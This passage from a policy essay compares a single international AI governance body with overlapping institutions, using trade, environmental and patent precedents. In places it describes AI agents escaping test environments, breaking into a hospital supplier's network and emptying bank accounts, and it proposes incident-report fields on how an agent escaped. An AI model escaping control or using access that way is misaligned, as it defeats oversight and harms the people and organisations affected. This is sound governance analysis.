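The two missions also need different relationships with the public. Near-term work depends on members of the public reporting problems. For example, the website where the Arizona Attorney General's Office published *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* also has pages for consumer and civil rights complaints. An agency that studies how a model might help someone build a biological weapon cannot be nearly as open, because its most alarming test results could serve as instructions.

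Only a few companies can train frontier models, and an agency could plausibly keep an inspector at each. But many employers use hiring software, and the harm may come from how one of them configured it. Overseeing them calls for standard forms, local offices and many employment lawyers.

### Two separate domains?

Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that AI governance is not a single subject. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or exceeds people across many kinds of task. Max uses "low-AGI" for commercial systems that serve the public and "high-AGI" for systems that states build for defence and intelligence. The names come from the field of international relations, which has long distinguished high politics (security and survival) from low politics (matters such as trade and technical cooperation).

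Commercial developers follow the market and answer to regulators and public opinion. Security establishments work in secret, answer to the state and plan against rivals they seldom meet. Max thinks these conditions encourage practical cooperation in the commercial sphere and abstract fear in the security sphere. On this view, only the commercial sphere has a genuine regime complex, or set of overlapping rules. NATO and China, for instance, share no rules for military AI, and a cleverly designed institution would not change that.

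Max relies heavily on a 2020 study by the political scientist Tom Casier, who found that the EU and Russia kept trading energy while their political relations deteriorated. Much of that trade collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which weakens the example. Max acknowledges that governments can deliberately extend a conflict to commerce, for example through sanctions, but still describes the energy cooperation as continuing.

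A larger difficulty is that Max separates commercial systems from state systems, not near-term harms from catastrophic risks. Workday's software and the models that attacked Hugging Face are both commercial. An intelligence agency's surveillance system that wrongly singles out a minority would count as a state system, even though the harm is near-term.

General-purpose models also cross the line between commercial and security uses. The attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign apparently worked for a state, but they used an ordinary commercial coding tool. Max accepts that ideas and staff move from companies to security programmes, and that governments dispute where the boundary lies. American controls on chip exports, for example, turned a commercial matter into a security one. The division may still explain why states keep military programmes out of civilian bodies, as they did with the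 UN panel, but it does not provide a way to split the work on commercial models.

### One incident report, field by field

Incident reporting shows more exactly how much of the work the two missions could share. Imagine two incidents with the same model. A chatbot tells a 15-year-old girl to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and she has a seizure. In the same week, an agent escapes from a company's test environment and breaks into a hospital supplier's network. A consumer protection agency investigates the first incident and an agency for catastrophic risk investigates the second. A form that served both might look like this:

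| Field | Consumer agency needs it | Catastrophic-risk agency needs it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, model and version | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| Dates of the incident and its discovery | Yes | Yes | Everyone |
| What the system did, in plain words | Yes | Yes | Everyone, without victims' names |
| Number of people hurt and money lost | Yes | Yes | Everyone, as totals |
| Safeguards in place at the time | Yes | Yes | Both agencies; a summary for the public |
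| Company using the model, and its settings | Yes | Sometimes | Both agencies and the victim |
| Full record of the conversation | Yes | Sometimes | Investigators and the victim |
| Victim's age, health, race or disability | Yes | Rarely | Consumer agency and the victim |
| Victim's losses and legal claim | Yes | No | Consumer agency, the victim and the court |
| Method of the break-in and any unfixed flaw | Rarely | Yes | Investigators and those who must fix it |
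| How the agent escaped | Rarely | Yes | Investigators and the developer |
| Whether a copy is still running | Rarely | Yes, at once | Emergency staff and possible targets |

Both agencies need the first five fields. The exact version matters because a developer may fix one version and leave the same fault in another. The two dates show how long the company took to notice. In the Hugging Face case, it took days, by OpenAI's account. Much of the data-sharing that Kasirzadeh recommends could start with these fields, since they would let officials notice the same model causing trouble in hospitals, banks and schools.

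The girl's age and illness matter to the consumer agency because they affect her legal protection and her losses. The other agency has more urgent questions, above all whether a copy of the agent is still active. California's SB 53 already sets a shorter reporting deadline when lives are in danger.

Both agencies would keep secrets, but for different reasons and different lengths of time. The girl's medical details should stay private permanently, though she and her lawyer must be able to read them. The method of the break-in should stay secret until the supplier and others with the same flaw have repaired it. After that, publishing it may help other defenders. Classifying the whole report would prevent the girl's lawyer from using it, while putting it all in a public court file would let another attacker use the method.

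The form must also cover incidents that hurt nobody. The catastrophic-risk agency may learn more from an agent that escapes and does no damage than from anything else in its files, while a consumer agency would have nobody to compensate. A rule that required reports only after an injury would miss these cases.

Biased hiring tools create the opposite problem, because they may injure many people without a visible incident. Suppose a tool passes 30 of every 100 applicants under 40 and 15 of every 100 older ones. A rejected applicant of 55 can't see the difference, since the tool also rejects 70 of every 100 younger people. Detecting it requires comparing the two groups, using records of everyone who applied. California's record-keeping rule for employers helps with that, but an incident form does not. A joint reporting system could therefore work well for chatbots and agents and still miss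 most of the harm that Mobley alleges.

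## What would a single international body do better, and how could it fail?

The fullest comparison of one AI institution with many is still the one Cihon and colleagues presented in early 2020. A companion paper, *Fragmentation and the Future* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), applies the same trade-offs to machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Both papers assess centralisation in general, across issues from cyberwarfare to driverless vehicles and lost jobs, but neither addresses whether one institution should handle all of them. Cihon and colleagues say only that a well-designed central body could be beneficial if it covered "a set of coherent issues", which leaves open whether near-term harms and catastrophic risk belong in the same set.

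### Authority, cost and staff

A single body would mainly gain authority over states and rival institutions. Cihon and colleagues give the example of the WTO's influence on environmental treaties. They say this influence did not exist before the WTO was founded, although countries had been negotiating tariffs together since 1947. A central AI body might have a similar influence on the OECD or on standards organisations. It could also act on its own forecasts instead of passing them to another body.

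Oberthür and Gehring (2004), in *Reforming International Environmental Governance*, explain the WTO's power differently. They think that turning the old tariff agreement into an organisation changed little by itself, and that the WTO is strong because a country that keeps its own market closed may lose access to everyone else's. Countries have no such leverage when protecting the ozone layer. A country that goes on using ozone-destroying chemicals still benefits when others stop, and the others can hardly punish it by damaging the ozone layer themselves.

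Protection from an AI catastrophe is like the ozone layer in that states benefit from it even if they refuse to help. If most states stop their companies from releasing models that help people make pathogens, the remaining states are safer too. A central body couldn't withhold that safety from states that refuse to join, so it would need to withhold something else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and others for an International AI Organisation, which would certify states that comply with international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. That might work, but the pressure to join would come from the trade restrictions, which separate treaties can also use. The Montreal Protocol and the convention on trade in endangered species both allow trade sanctions, although no world environment organisation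 oversees them.

A single body would also cost less to take part in, though this is a smaller gain. When many institutions share a subject, governments pay for several secretariats, file several sets of reports and fly to several cities. In *The Organization of the Impossible*, von Moltke (2001) noted that a single bulletin covered 130 to 150 days of environmental negotiations a year, counting only the largest ones. Poor states and small charities can't send people to all of them, as rich states can. Cihon and colleagues expect one AI body to make participation easier for poor states and small charities.

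Oberthür and Gehring doubt that merging secretariats saves much, because secretariats cost little to run compared with what countries spend carrying out the treaties. The savings also depend on older institutions giving up their AI work. If UNESCO and the OECD kept it after a new body opened, a small country would have one more meeting to attend.

The shortage of technical staff is a better reason to combine institutions. Every institution that deals with AI needs people who understand machine learning, and must compete with companies to hire them. Von Moltke opposed a single environmental organisation but still saw a case for a shared scientific assessment body, which could gather experts on elephants one year and on hormone-disrupting chemicals the next. An AI testing team could likewise move from testing medical advice to testing cyberattack capabilities. The team wouldn't need to belong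 to a central regulator, though, since several institutions could share its results.

### Slow to found and hard to change

Founding a central institution can take years. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 91 months to reach a 38% cut among 125 parties. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling at the pace the UN's scientific panel cites, it would double at least 13 times in 91 months.

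The Uruguay Round's agenda had grown along with its membership, to include services and intellectual property. An integrated body would likewise add subjects, even if it added no members. Cihon and colleagues also point out that talks on new technologies tend to drag when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know far more than governments, and both are true of AI.

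Some recent AI institutions have formed much faster. WAICO had a signed founding agreement a year after China announced it, and the UN created its scientific panel within a year of its advisory committee's recommendation. But neither can order a company to do anything, which presumably made them easier to set up. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A strong AI body might therefore form quickly, but only after the kind of event it was meant to prevent.

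Once it exists, a permanent body may still act faster than a series of new negotiations. Members of the ozone regime can tighten their binding targets by a qualified majority, so one reluctant government can't hold up the rest. That speed comes from the voting rules, so a central AI body that needed every member's consent could be slower than a small treaty that didn't.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution might fail before it could adapt. Early choices about an institution's members, votes and purpose are often hard to undo. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its participation and rule-making in the 1990s. An AI body with a mandate written around chatbots might have similar trouble adapting to agents that break into computers.

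The body's design can reduce this problem. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set date unless members renew it. A modular structure lets members add or replace one part of an agreement without reopening the rest. Cihon and colleagues also suggest scheduled renegotiation and rules based on broad principles. These devices have drawbacks. A sunset clause removes an obsolete rule about chatbots, but it also gives a government that dislikes a good rule a regular chance to let it lapse.

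### One target, one failure

A central body gives lobbyists a single target. Cihon and colleagues cite the World Health Organization, which critics accused of yielding to undue corporate influence during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But a company that can afford to attend every forum can also influence a patchwork of separate bodies. Which arrangement is easier to capture probably depends on who else takes part. A central body with open meetings and well-funded critics might resist corporate influence better than ten obscure committees would.

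Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory committee on AI, thinks the problem is worse than regulatory capture. Private companies already decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members committed to making their digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Moving all AI governance into one institution would not change who makes these decisions unless governments used their own power over companies, as the United States has done with its export controls on chips.

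With a single body, one failure can also affect many issues. If a flagship AI institution collapsed publicly, governments might lose confidence in later, better proposals. If it survived but achieved nothing, it might block a replacement. A patchwork of separate institutions would fail completely only if all of them failed at once.

That protection is limited because it requires institutions that can do each other's jobs. If UNESCO abandoned its recommendation, the OECD's principles against discrimination would remain. But if governments gave one small specialised agency the job of ordering developers to shut down escaped agents, and that agency failed, other AI institutions could do little to replace it.

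Cihon and colleagues think a poorly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, and they recommend watching whether existing institutions organise themselves before creating one. They also admit that the real obstacle may be geopolitical. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the start, and may owe their power more to that than to their structure. Maas has since written a book of more than 600 pages, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), but Chesterman observes that even this does not offer a single blueprint.

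### The World Environment Organization

Governments and scholars had nearly the same argument about the environment for four decades. According to *World Environment Organization*, the American strategist George Kennan made the first proposal, for an agency of "a small group of advanced nations". In 1972 governments founded the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) instead and deliberately kept it small. They then wrote one treaty after another, many with their own secretariats.

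In 1994 the lawyer Daniel Esty proposed a global environmental organisation as a counterweight to the new WTO. Politicians supported the idea, including President Jacques Chirac of France and, more surprisingly, the head of the WTO, Renato Ruggiero. Von Moltke suspected that trade officials mainly wanted somebody else to handle environmental complaints.

In *Institutional Reform of International Environmental Policy*, Biermann and Simonis (2000) argued for an organisation with limited powers, more like the World Health Organization than a world authority that could punish states. It would coordinate the treaties, help poorer countries pay for their obligations and develop environmental law. In 1989, 24 countries had called for an authority to protect the atmosphere that could act without unanimity, but France was the only permanent member of the Security Council to sign. Biermann and Simonis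 also expected that only developing countries would ever face sanctions from a world authority.

Their best example was that the Kyoto Protocol's credits for absorbing carbon might reward a country for clearing old forest full of species and planting fast-growing trees, while another treaty was trying to save those species. A common organisation might have noticed the conflict earlier. Esty and Maria Ivanova, who also supported the idea, stressed the waste of having so many secretariats and meetings.

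In *Stunting Green Progress* (*Financial Times*, July 2000), Calestous Juma argued against advocates of a single environmental agency. His main objection was that environmental problems are too different for one institution, since methods for slowing global warming don't easily carry over to protecting endangered species. He also thought a new agency would not fix weak enforcement, since the treaties were weak partly because governments could not agree on how to enforce them.

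Von Moltke extended the argument to national governments. France's first environment minister had called the job "the ministry of the impossible", and even the US Environmental Protection Agency shared responsibility for the environment with the departments in charge of forests, oceans, energy and farming. National environment ministries never governed the whole environment, which weakens the comparison Cihon and colleagues later drew between them and an AI body. Von Moltke preferred to group related treaties into perhaps three or four organisations. One could cover biodiversity, wetlands and migratory species, for example, and another could cover toxic chemicals.

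Oberthür and Gehring made the most systematic case against the proposal by asking what form the organisation could take:

- *An umbrella like the UN* would leave each treaty's members to decide as before. It might save some money on administration, but the conflict over forests would continue.
- *Joint negotiations like the WTO's* would put climate, ozone and biodiversity into one bargain. Countries could trade concessions, but the talks would become much more complicated, and a country that disliked one part would have a reason to stay out of everything.
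- *A powerful authority like the EU* could take majority votes and hold members to the results. It would probably improve matters, but few states outside Europe would give up so much sovereignty.

They concluded that a World Environment Organization could not be realistic, significant and beneficial at the same time. Like Adil Najam, another critic, they complained that its supporters had never shown why an organisation would govern better than the existing treaties. But in *Global Environmental Governance*, Najam, Papa and Taiyab found that the existing system had outgrown its original design, needed a lot of maintenance and contained redundancies.

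In *The Emerging Debate on the Need for a World Environment Organization*, Biermann also recommends getting there gradually, by making UNEP a full international organisation first, leaving the treaties separate, and bringing them closer together only in the long run. Governments did not complete even the first step. At the Rio+20 conference in June 2012, the EU tried and failed to turn UNEP into a specialised UN agency. That December the General Assembly opened UNEP's 58-member council to every UN member, which UN News' *World governments agree to boost global status of UN environmental agency* (2012) described as UNEP's first major restructuring in four decades. UNEP's share of the regular UN budget more than doubled for 2014–15 but remained small. Kostakos wrote in *International Environmental Governance and UNEP's Future* (2014) that there were still more than 500 environmental treaties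 and some 20 other organisations in the field.

The opponents more or less won, but that does not prove them right about the patchwork. UNEP's own assessment in 2012 found significant progress on only four of 90 leading environmental goals, though a central organisation might have done no better. Hanschel (2013), in *UNEP plus X?*, suspected that governments lacked political will more than they lacked the right institution. About half of the Rio conference's time was set aside for institutional questions, and Hanschel feared that agreement on procedure could hide a lack of progress on emissions and money. Even Ivanova wrote in 2012 that agency status was "not a panacea". The idea came back in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Towards a Global Environment Agency* (2021).

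The UN's attempt at AI governance went much the same way. According to Chesterman, when governments discussed it at the 2024 Summit of the Future, there was no appetite for an ambitious institution and no money for one.

### When the mandate covers both kinds of risk

Widening an AI body's mandate to cover both near-term harms and catastrophic risk would probably help its technical work most, since the same testers can check a frontier model for both. The gain is smaller for harms that depend on how a customer uses a product, as in the Workday dispute.

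A wider mandate would add less to the body's authority. A country that stops biased hiring protects its own job seekers, whatever its neighbours do. Chesterman thinks that governments can deal with bias and ordinary product safety by applying existing human rights norms and liability laws, and that the serious global gap is the lack of firm limits on AI that people cannot control or contain. Some near-term harms, including fraud and fake images, do cross borders. But while states might cut off trade with a country over a model that helped people build biological weapons, it is hard to imagine them doing so over badly audited hiring software.

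A wider agenda can make a bargain easier if different countries want different things. Oberthür and Gehring saw little chance of this in environmental talks, where the United States was reluctant on most subjects. The chances may be better for AI, because the leading AI powers could promise training and access to technology in return for poorer countries accepting controls on dangerous uses. But that bargain would trade development assistance for safety commitments, and adding employment discrimination to the agenda would give neither side much to offer the other.

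Poorer countries would have more reason to take part in a body that dealt with fraud, jobs and unsafe products as well as catastrophic risk, but doing so might not be much easier for them. Climate negotiators regularly split into separate groups for different agenda items, and an AI body with both missions would have to do the same. A country with two AI diplomats would spend less on travel but could still cover only two meetings at a time.

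Combining the two mandates could increase or reduce the risk of regulatory capture. A company that won over the director of an integrated body would gain influence over rules on both hiring software and frontier models. But the wider mandate would bring in trade unions, consumer lawyers and civil rights groups, which might have ignored an agency concerned only with pathogens and runaway agents. Cihon and colleagues consider capture a greater danger when companies share their expertise without adversarial civil society groups to check them.

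A single body would be slower, and its failure would do more damage. Juma warned that a world environment agency would have to cover every conceivable human activity. A body responsible for near-term AI harms would have almost as wide a remit, since hospitals, schools, banks and employers all use AI. A body for catastrophic risk alone could begin with a few developers. If its founding treaty also had to settle rules for hiring and chatbots, a dispute over employment law could delay its power to stop a dangerous model. Negotiators could avoid this by letting each part of the treaty take effect separately, as EU decisions do, but a state could then accept the part it liked and refuse the other. The EU prevents that by requiring its members to accept all their commitments or leave.

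## How do governments and companies exploit overlapping institutions?

When several institutions cover the same subject, governments can pick the parts they like. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2009) distinguishes forum shopping, in which a government seeks a favourable decision on one problem, from regime shifting, in which it tries to move a whole subject to another institution to change the rules over time. A government can also weaken a rule in one institution by writing a conflicting rule in another, which is called strategic inconsistency, or it can found a rival institution.

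### Picking the judge

Trade disputes are a simple example of forum shopping. Many countries belong both to the WTO and to regional trade agreements with their own dispute procedures. A government with a complaint works out which of them could hear it, and then how a ruling from each would affect the rest of its trade. Busch (2007) argues in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade* that the choice depends on how widely the government wants the precedent to apply.

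Suppose Canada objects to an American rule on food labels. A regional ruling would affect only Canada's North American trade, while a WTO ruling might also help it challenge similar rules in Europe and Asia. But if Canada had a similar rule of its own, other countries could use the WTO precedent against it. Canada might then prefer the regional procedure, or not file at all.

Governments that expect criticism of their elections also shop among monitors. Alter and Meunier summarise research by Judith Kelley, who found that such governments encouraged friendly monitors and obstructed unfriendly ones, then used the conflicting reports to defend suspect results. The monitors also competed for publicity, so they gathered in capital cities, where the journalists were, instead of spreading across the countryside. Yet Kelley suggests that fewer governments might have admitted any monitors if the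 UN had made itself the main one. A government that could choose who tested its country's AI models would be similarly tempted to favour friendly testers, but might refuse testing altogether if it could not choose.

Real opportunities for forum shopping may be rarer than political scientists assume. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that the hardest trade issues tend to go to the WTO while governments settle easier ones elsewhere. The WTO then has fewer supporters, because countries that got what they wanted from a side deal care less about the main talks. A central AI body could end up in the same position if the G7 and the OECD kept handling the issues that were easy to agree on.

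### How patents moved to the trade talks

Intellectual property is the best-known case of regime shifting. Developing countries had a lot of influence in the UN Conference on Trade and Development, so rich countries tried to keep the subject out of it. They preferred the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright.

WIPO did not give them what they wanted either. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, describes how developing countries tried to revise the main patent treaty at WIPO. They wanted more freedom to restrict patents and to let other manufacturers make patented drugs without the patent owner's consent. Rich countries came to the talks to prevent any weakening of patents but ended up demanding stronger ones, and by 1985 the talks had failed.

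American companies then pushed intellectual property into the Uruguay Round of trade talks. It did not obviously belong there, because the talks were supposed to open markets and a patent is a temporary monopoly. In 1986 the US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, complained to the companies that the governments of Canada, Europe and Japan were under no pressure from their own industries, and that no deal was possible without those governments. Supporters spent years winning over other businesses and officials. The Motion Picture Association of America also lobbied for Yeutter's office to have more staff.

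The great advantage of the trade talks was that they covered nearly everything at once. Developing countries wanted to sell more to rich ones, and to do so they had to accept the whole package, including TRIPS, a 1994 agreement on intellectual property. The new WTO could also enforce TRIPS through its dispute procedure. All but the least developed countries had to bring their laws into line with it by 2005.

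Developing countries then shifted regimes too, as Helfer (2009) describes in *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System*. They raised the issue of patents in institutions for public health, biodiversity, farming and human rights, whose missions were closer to their interests. For example, they encouraged the World Health Organization to speak about balancing patents against public health, cited such statements at the WTO, and negotiated for exceptions in the global rules. Alter and Meunier judge that TRIPS did not change fundamentally. But developing countries secured more flexibility than American and European patent owners may have liked, and could better resist American pressure for even stricter bilateral deals.

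A dispute over an AI rule might be equally hard to confine to one institution. If a security institution restricted the open release of powerful models, governments that opposed the restriction could raise it at a development agency as a question of poor countries' access to technology.

### Who owns a plant's genes?

The idea of a regime complex came from a study of plants, Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). It explains that for most of history, almost anybody could take a seed or a cutting from another country and breed from it. This became harder to sustain once companies could make money from genetic engineering. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a genetically engineered bacterium, and American companies wanted similar protection abroad. Developing countries had supplied many of the original plants for little compensation, and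 now faced paying for varieties that foreign companies had bred from them.

Developing countries responded with strategic inconsistency. Countries using this strategy adopt a rule at an institution where they have the votes, choosing one that plainly contradicts a rule elsewhere, and then bargain over how to remove the contradiction. Developing countries had the votes at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). In 1983 the FAO adopted a non-binding Undertaking that treated all plant genetic resources, including improved varieties, as a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. This contradicted an existing treaty, known by its French initials, UPOV, which gave breeders rights over new varieties.

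The Undertaking was mostly a symbolic victory. Eight industrialised countries registered formal reservations, and industrialised countries kept collecting wild plants freely while refusing to share their improved varieties.

Then the developing countries changed their minds. Environmentalists and drug companies had begun to describe rainforests as stores of undiscovered medicines, and in 1991 the drug company Merck paid a Costa Rican institute for the right to search for them. If the plants were that valuable, it made more sense to own them than to share them. That year the FAO recognised each state's sovereign rights over its plants, which reversed the position of 1983. By the mid-1990s five sets of rules overlapped:

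| Institution or agreement | Most influential participants | Position on plant genes |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV (1961) | Plant breeders | Breeders have rights over new varieties, but rivals may breed from them |
| FAO Undertaking (1983, revised 1991) | Agriculture ministries | First common to all, then subject to state sovereignty |
| International gene banks | Crop researchers | Open to everyone |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Environment ministries | States control their wild plants and should share in the profits |
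| TRIPS (1994) | Trade negotiators and patent lawyers | States must protect new varieties through patents or an effective alternative |

Mostly the same countries joined the biodiversity convention and the WTO, but they sent environment ministries to the first and trade ministries to the second. The environment ministries discussed redistributing wealth at length. The trade ministries had planned to review the WTO's TRIPS rules on plants in 1998 but had hardly begun by the end of 2003. Raustiala and Victor think powerful states sometimes found this split convenient, because the biodiversity convention could serve as a "holding pen" for complaints they wanted to keep out of the WTO. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could serve the same purpose if poorer countries discuss jobs and discrimination there every year while the leading AI powers settle security questions among themselves.

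The contradictions caused practical problems for the gene banks, which had always shared their seeds. Under the biodiversity convention, a country could demand payment for plants that came from its territory. A modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains, so dividing the profits by country of origin was nearly impossible. Breeders who worked with poor farmers also feared that the attempt would slow the development of new crops. Negotiators took about a decade to produce a new treaty, which created a common pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Anyone who sold products developed from the pool had to pay part of the profits into a conservation fund.

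### A conflict nobody planned

Governments can also create contradictory rules by accident, as they did with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate. When governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, there was no climate treaty. Ten years later, the Kyoto Protocol listed HFCs among the greenhouse gases that rich countries had to limit. A refrigerator manufacturer that used HFCs could then help a country meet its ozone commitments while making its climate commitments harder to meet.

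Governments agreed to phase down HFCs only in 2016, through the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, and Cihon and colleagues note that even this amendment has a long implementation period. Nobody had gained a bargaining advantage from the contradiction, whereas developing countries had hoped to gain one from the Undertaking. The contradiction lasted because the people who wrote and ran the ozone rules were responsible only for ozone.

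AI rules could conflict in a similar way. A privacy regulator might tell developers to delete users' conversations within a few days to protect people who had confided in a chatbot. But investigators of a cyberattack might need those records to learn what the attackers had asked the model to do. An integrated body would be more likely to notice the conflict before the rule took effect, if its privacy lawyers and security staff talked to each other.

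### Founding a rival

Morse and Keohane (2014) call it "contested multilateralism" when dissatisfied coalitions use one institution to challenge another. One form is regime shifting, and the other is competitive regime creation, in which the coalition sets up a new institution. The coalition may first demand changes from within and threaten to leave. If the threats fail, it has to persuade enough states to join the alternative.

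China created the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank to have more influence than it had in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which give the United States and its European allies special roles that poorly reflect the present distribution of power. The United States tried to undermine the new bank, but according to Alter and Raustiala, the bank pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year of operation. WAICO also gives China the advantages of a founder in AI.

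### Who gains?

All of this takes money and staff, so it usually favours strong states. Alter and Raustiala cite the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who argues that having many institutions brings back power-based politics. States feel less bound by any one agreement, and monitors find it harder to identify and punish violators. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs add that powerful states can threaten to abandon an institution for a more sympathetic one. A small country can make the same threat, but the other members may not mind if it leaves.

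Power alone does not explain the outcome on patents. Sell points out that the United States already had an enormous market when it failed to get an agreement against counterfeit goods in 1979 and when it failed again at WIPO. It succeeded after domestic reforms made weak patent protection abroad a trade policy issue and gave companies a formal role in advising negotiators.

Weaker states and campaigners can use the same methods, especially when a few governments are blocking an agreement that others want. In the mid-1990s, states negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, could agree only to restrict landmines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one separately. They signed the Ottawa Treaty in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined.

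The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared Russia. Changing forums had broken the deadlock and produced a much stricter treaty, but it gave the campaigners no leverage over the largest military powers. Any country could ignore the treaty that Canada and the campaigners created, whereas most countries felt they had to join the organisation into which the United States had moved patents.

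### Choosing a forum for AI

Governments were moving AI negotiations between forums before ChatGPT existed. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. Cihon and colleagues recount that the United States vetoed the plan at the G7 in 2019, after which negotiations moved to the OECD. They led to the Global Partnership on AI, which the United States joined in 2020. In this case, changing forums helped bring in the state that had objected.

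The talks on autonomous weapons have partly followed the landmine precedent. They take place under the same convention and consensus rule, and by 2019 frustrated campaigners were threatening to take the issue to another forum. In May 2025 states also held consultations in New York under the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Russia had voted against holding them. Supporters of a ban have a better chance of progress in New York, but Cihon and colleagues warn that a change of forum can end in a weak agreement, or one that nobody carries out. Supporters would still have to persuade the states with the most advanced weapons to sign.

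Companies also choose which institutions to engage with. Leading AI firms sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI, but Cihon and colleagues saw little sign that the firms gave the same priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. This observation dates from 2020, and attendance is weak evidence of motive because a company may find one meeting more useful than another.

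In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers the most severe risks. It must still obey the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright, but has to show compliance another way. So even where one law covers both near-term harms and catastrophic risk, a developer may cooperate less closely on some parts than on others.

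### Moving the business instead

Companies can also escape a rule by moving an activity to a country with looser rules while still serving customers in the stricter one. This form of regulatory arbitrage places the work under a different country's law, whereas forum shopping is an attempt to get a different institution to decide.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, give Google Books as an example. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the "fair use" exception to copyright, and then made the service available in Europe. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it took place outside Europe.

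Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of the case in June 2025 because it could not establish that the training had taken place in Britain. The case shows that a country can be unable to apply its copyright law to a model its residents use every day, even when its courts are willing to hear the case. It does not show that Stability AI chose the training location to avoid British law.

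Although digital products are easy to supply from abroad, Lancieri and colleagues think companies seldom move to escape regulation, partly because governments can extend their laws beyond their borders. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that made the server's location irrelevant. The EU's AI Act also applies to some providers outside the EU.

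Companies may gain more from talking about international competition than from relocating, because a government that fears losing an industry may relax its rules before any company leaves. Lancieri and colleagues describe how European firms invoked the race for AI leadership to make the AI Act friendlier to them, and how technology companies invoked it to press California's governor to veto an AI safety bill in 2024.

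United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers might move to places with weaker safety rules, but gives no example of one doing so. Its argument about compliance costs is more convincing, since a large company can pay lawyers to follow dozens of national regimes and a start-up often cannot. A single international body could reduce those costs by setting common standards, but it would do much less to prevent relocation unless the countries with the loosest rules joined and enforced those standards.

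### Shopping inside one body

An integrated body would remove some opportunities for forum shopping, but probably not most of them. Alter and Raustiala argue that any new institution with a broad mandate will almost inevitably overlap with older ones. The UN's law of the sea convention took long, difficult negotiations and covers most of its subject, yet states still deal with some fishing and territorial questions elsewhere. AI would be harder to bring under one institution, because medical regulators, banking supervisors and armies all have to deal with it and would not hand over all of that work.

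Governments and companies would also choose among the body's own committees. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and empties several thousand bank accounts. A consumer committee could treat the incident as fraud and order refunds, while a committee for catastrophic risk could treat it as a loss of control and order the developer to withdraw the model. The developer would much rather pay the refunds, so it would describe the incident as fraud. Its home government might send a finance official to support that view, even if the government's security agency disagreed.

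A single body could at least settle such a dispute. Its governing council could decide which committee went first or let both act, whereas no council has that authority over the FAO and the WTO. But the member states would have to give the council that power, and they might prefer to leave the matter vague. Raustiala and Victor found that when negotiators had to settle many subjects by a deadline, they usually agreed on broad wording and postponed the disagreements. In the FAO's narrower talks, governments could wait until they agreed and then change the rule quickly, as they did in 1991. The founders of an integrated AI body would have dozens of subjects to settle and probably a summit deadline. If they put off deciding which committee handles a runaway agent that steals money, the developer could keep arguing for the refunds.

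## When do overlapping institutions work well together?

Overlap can also help governments get things done, since a proposal stuck in one institution may succeed in another. The best-known defence of such arrangements is Keohane and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010). They placed climate policy between a single comprehensive set of rules and scattered, unconnected institutions, because its institutions had some links but no overall design. In their view, states build a comprehensive regime only when nearly all the most powerful ones want similar things across the whole subject. That was roughly true of trade for several decades. On climate, governments differed too much in what they wanted and in what they could carry out at home.

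### Several attempts at once

Governments meant the UN's 1992 climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol to be the centre of climate policy. But Kyoto placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Other institutions made some progress anyway. At its 2009 summit in Pittsburgh, the G20 agreed on little about greenhouse gases, but it did agree to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, which encourage people to waste fuel. The World Bank began organising a fund to slow deforestation while the UN's talks on forests were stuck. According to some studies that Keohane and Victor cite, the Montreal Protocol did more to limit warming than Kyoto, despite its trouble with HFCs.

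They saw two advantages in this. One is flexibility across issues, since countries can agree on fuel subsidies without first agreeing on forests. The other is adaptability over time, since governments can change or abandon one part and leave the rest alone. For example, the Bush administration set up a six-country club called the Asia Pacific Partnership to promote low-carbon technology outside the Kyoto Protocol. It never achieved much, partly because some of the administration's officials opposed any effort to reduce warming. But nothing else depended on it, and the administration soon tried a larger club of sixteen.

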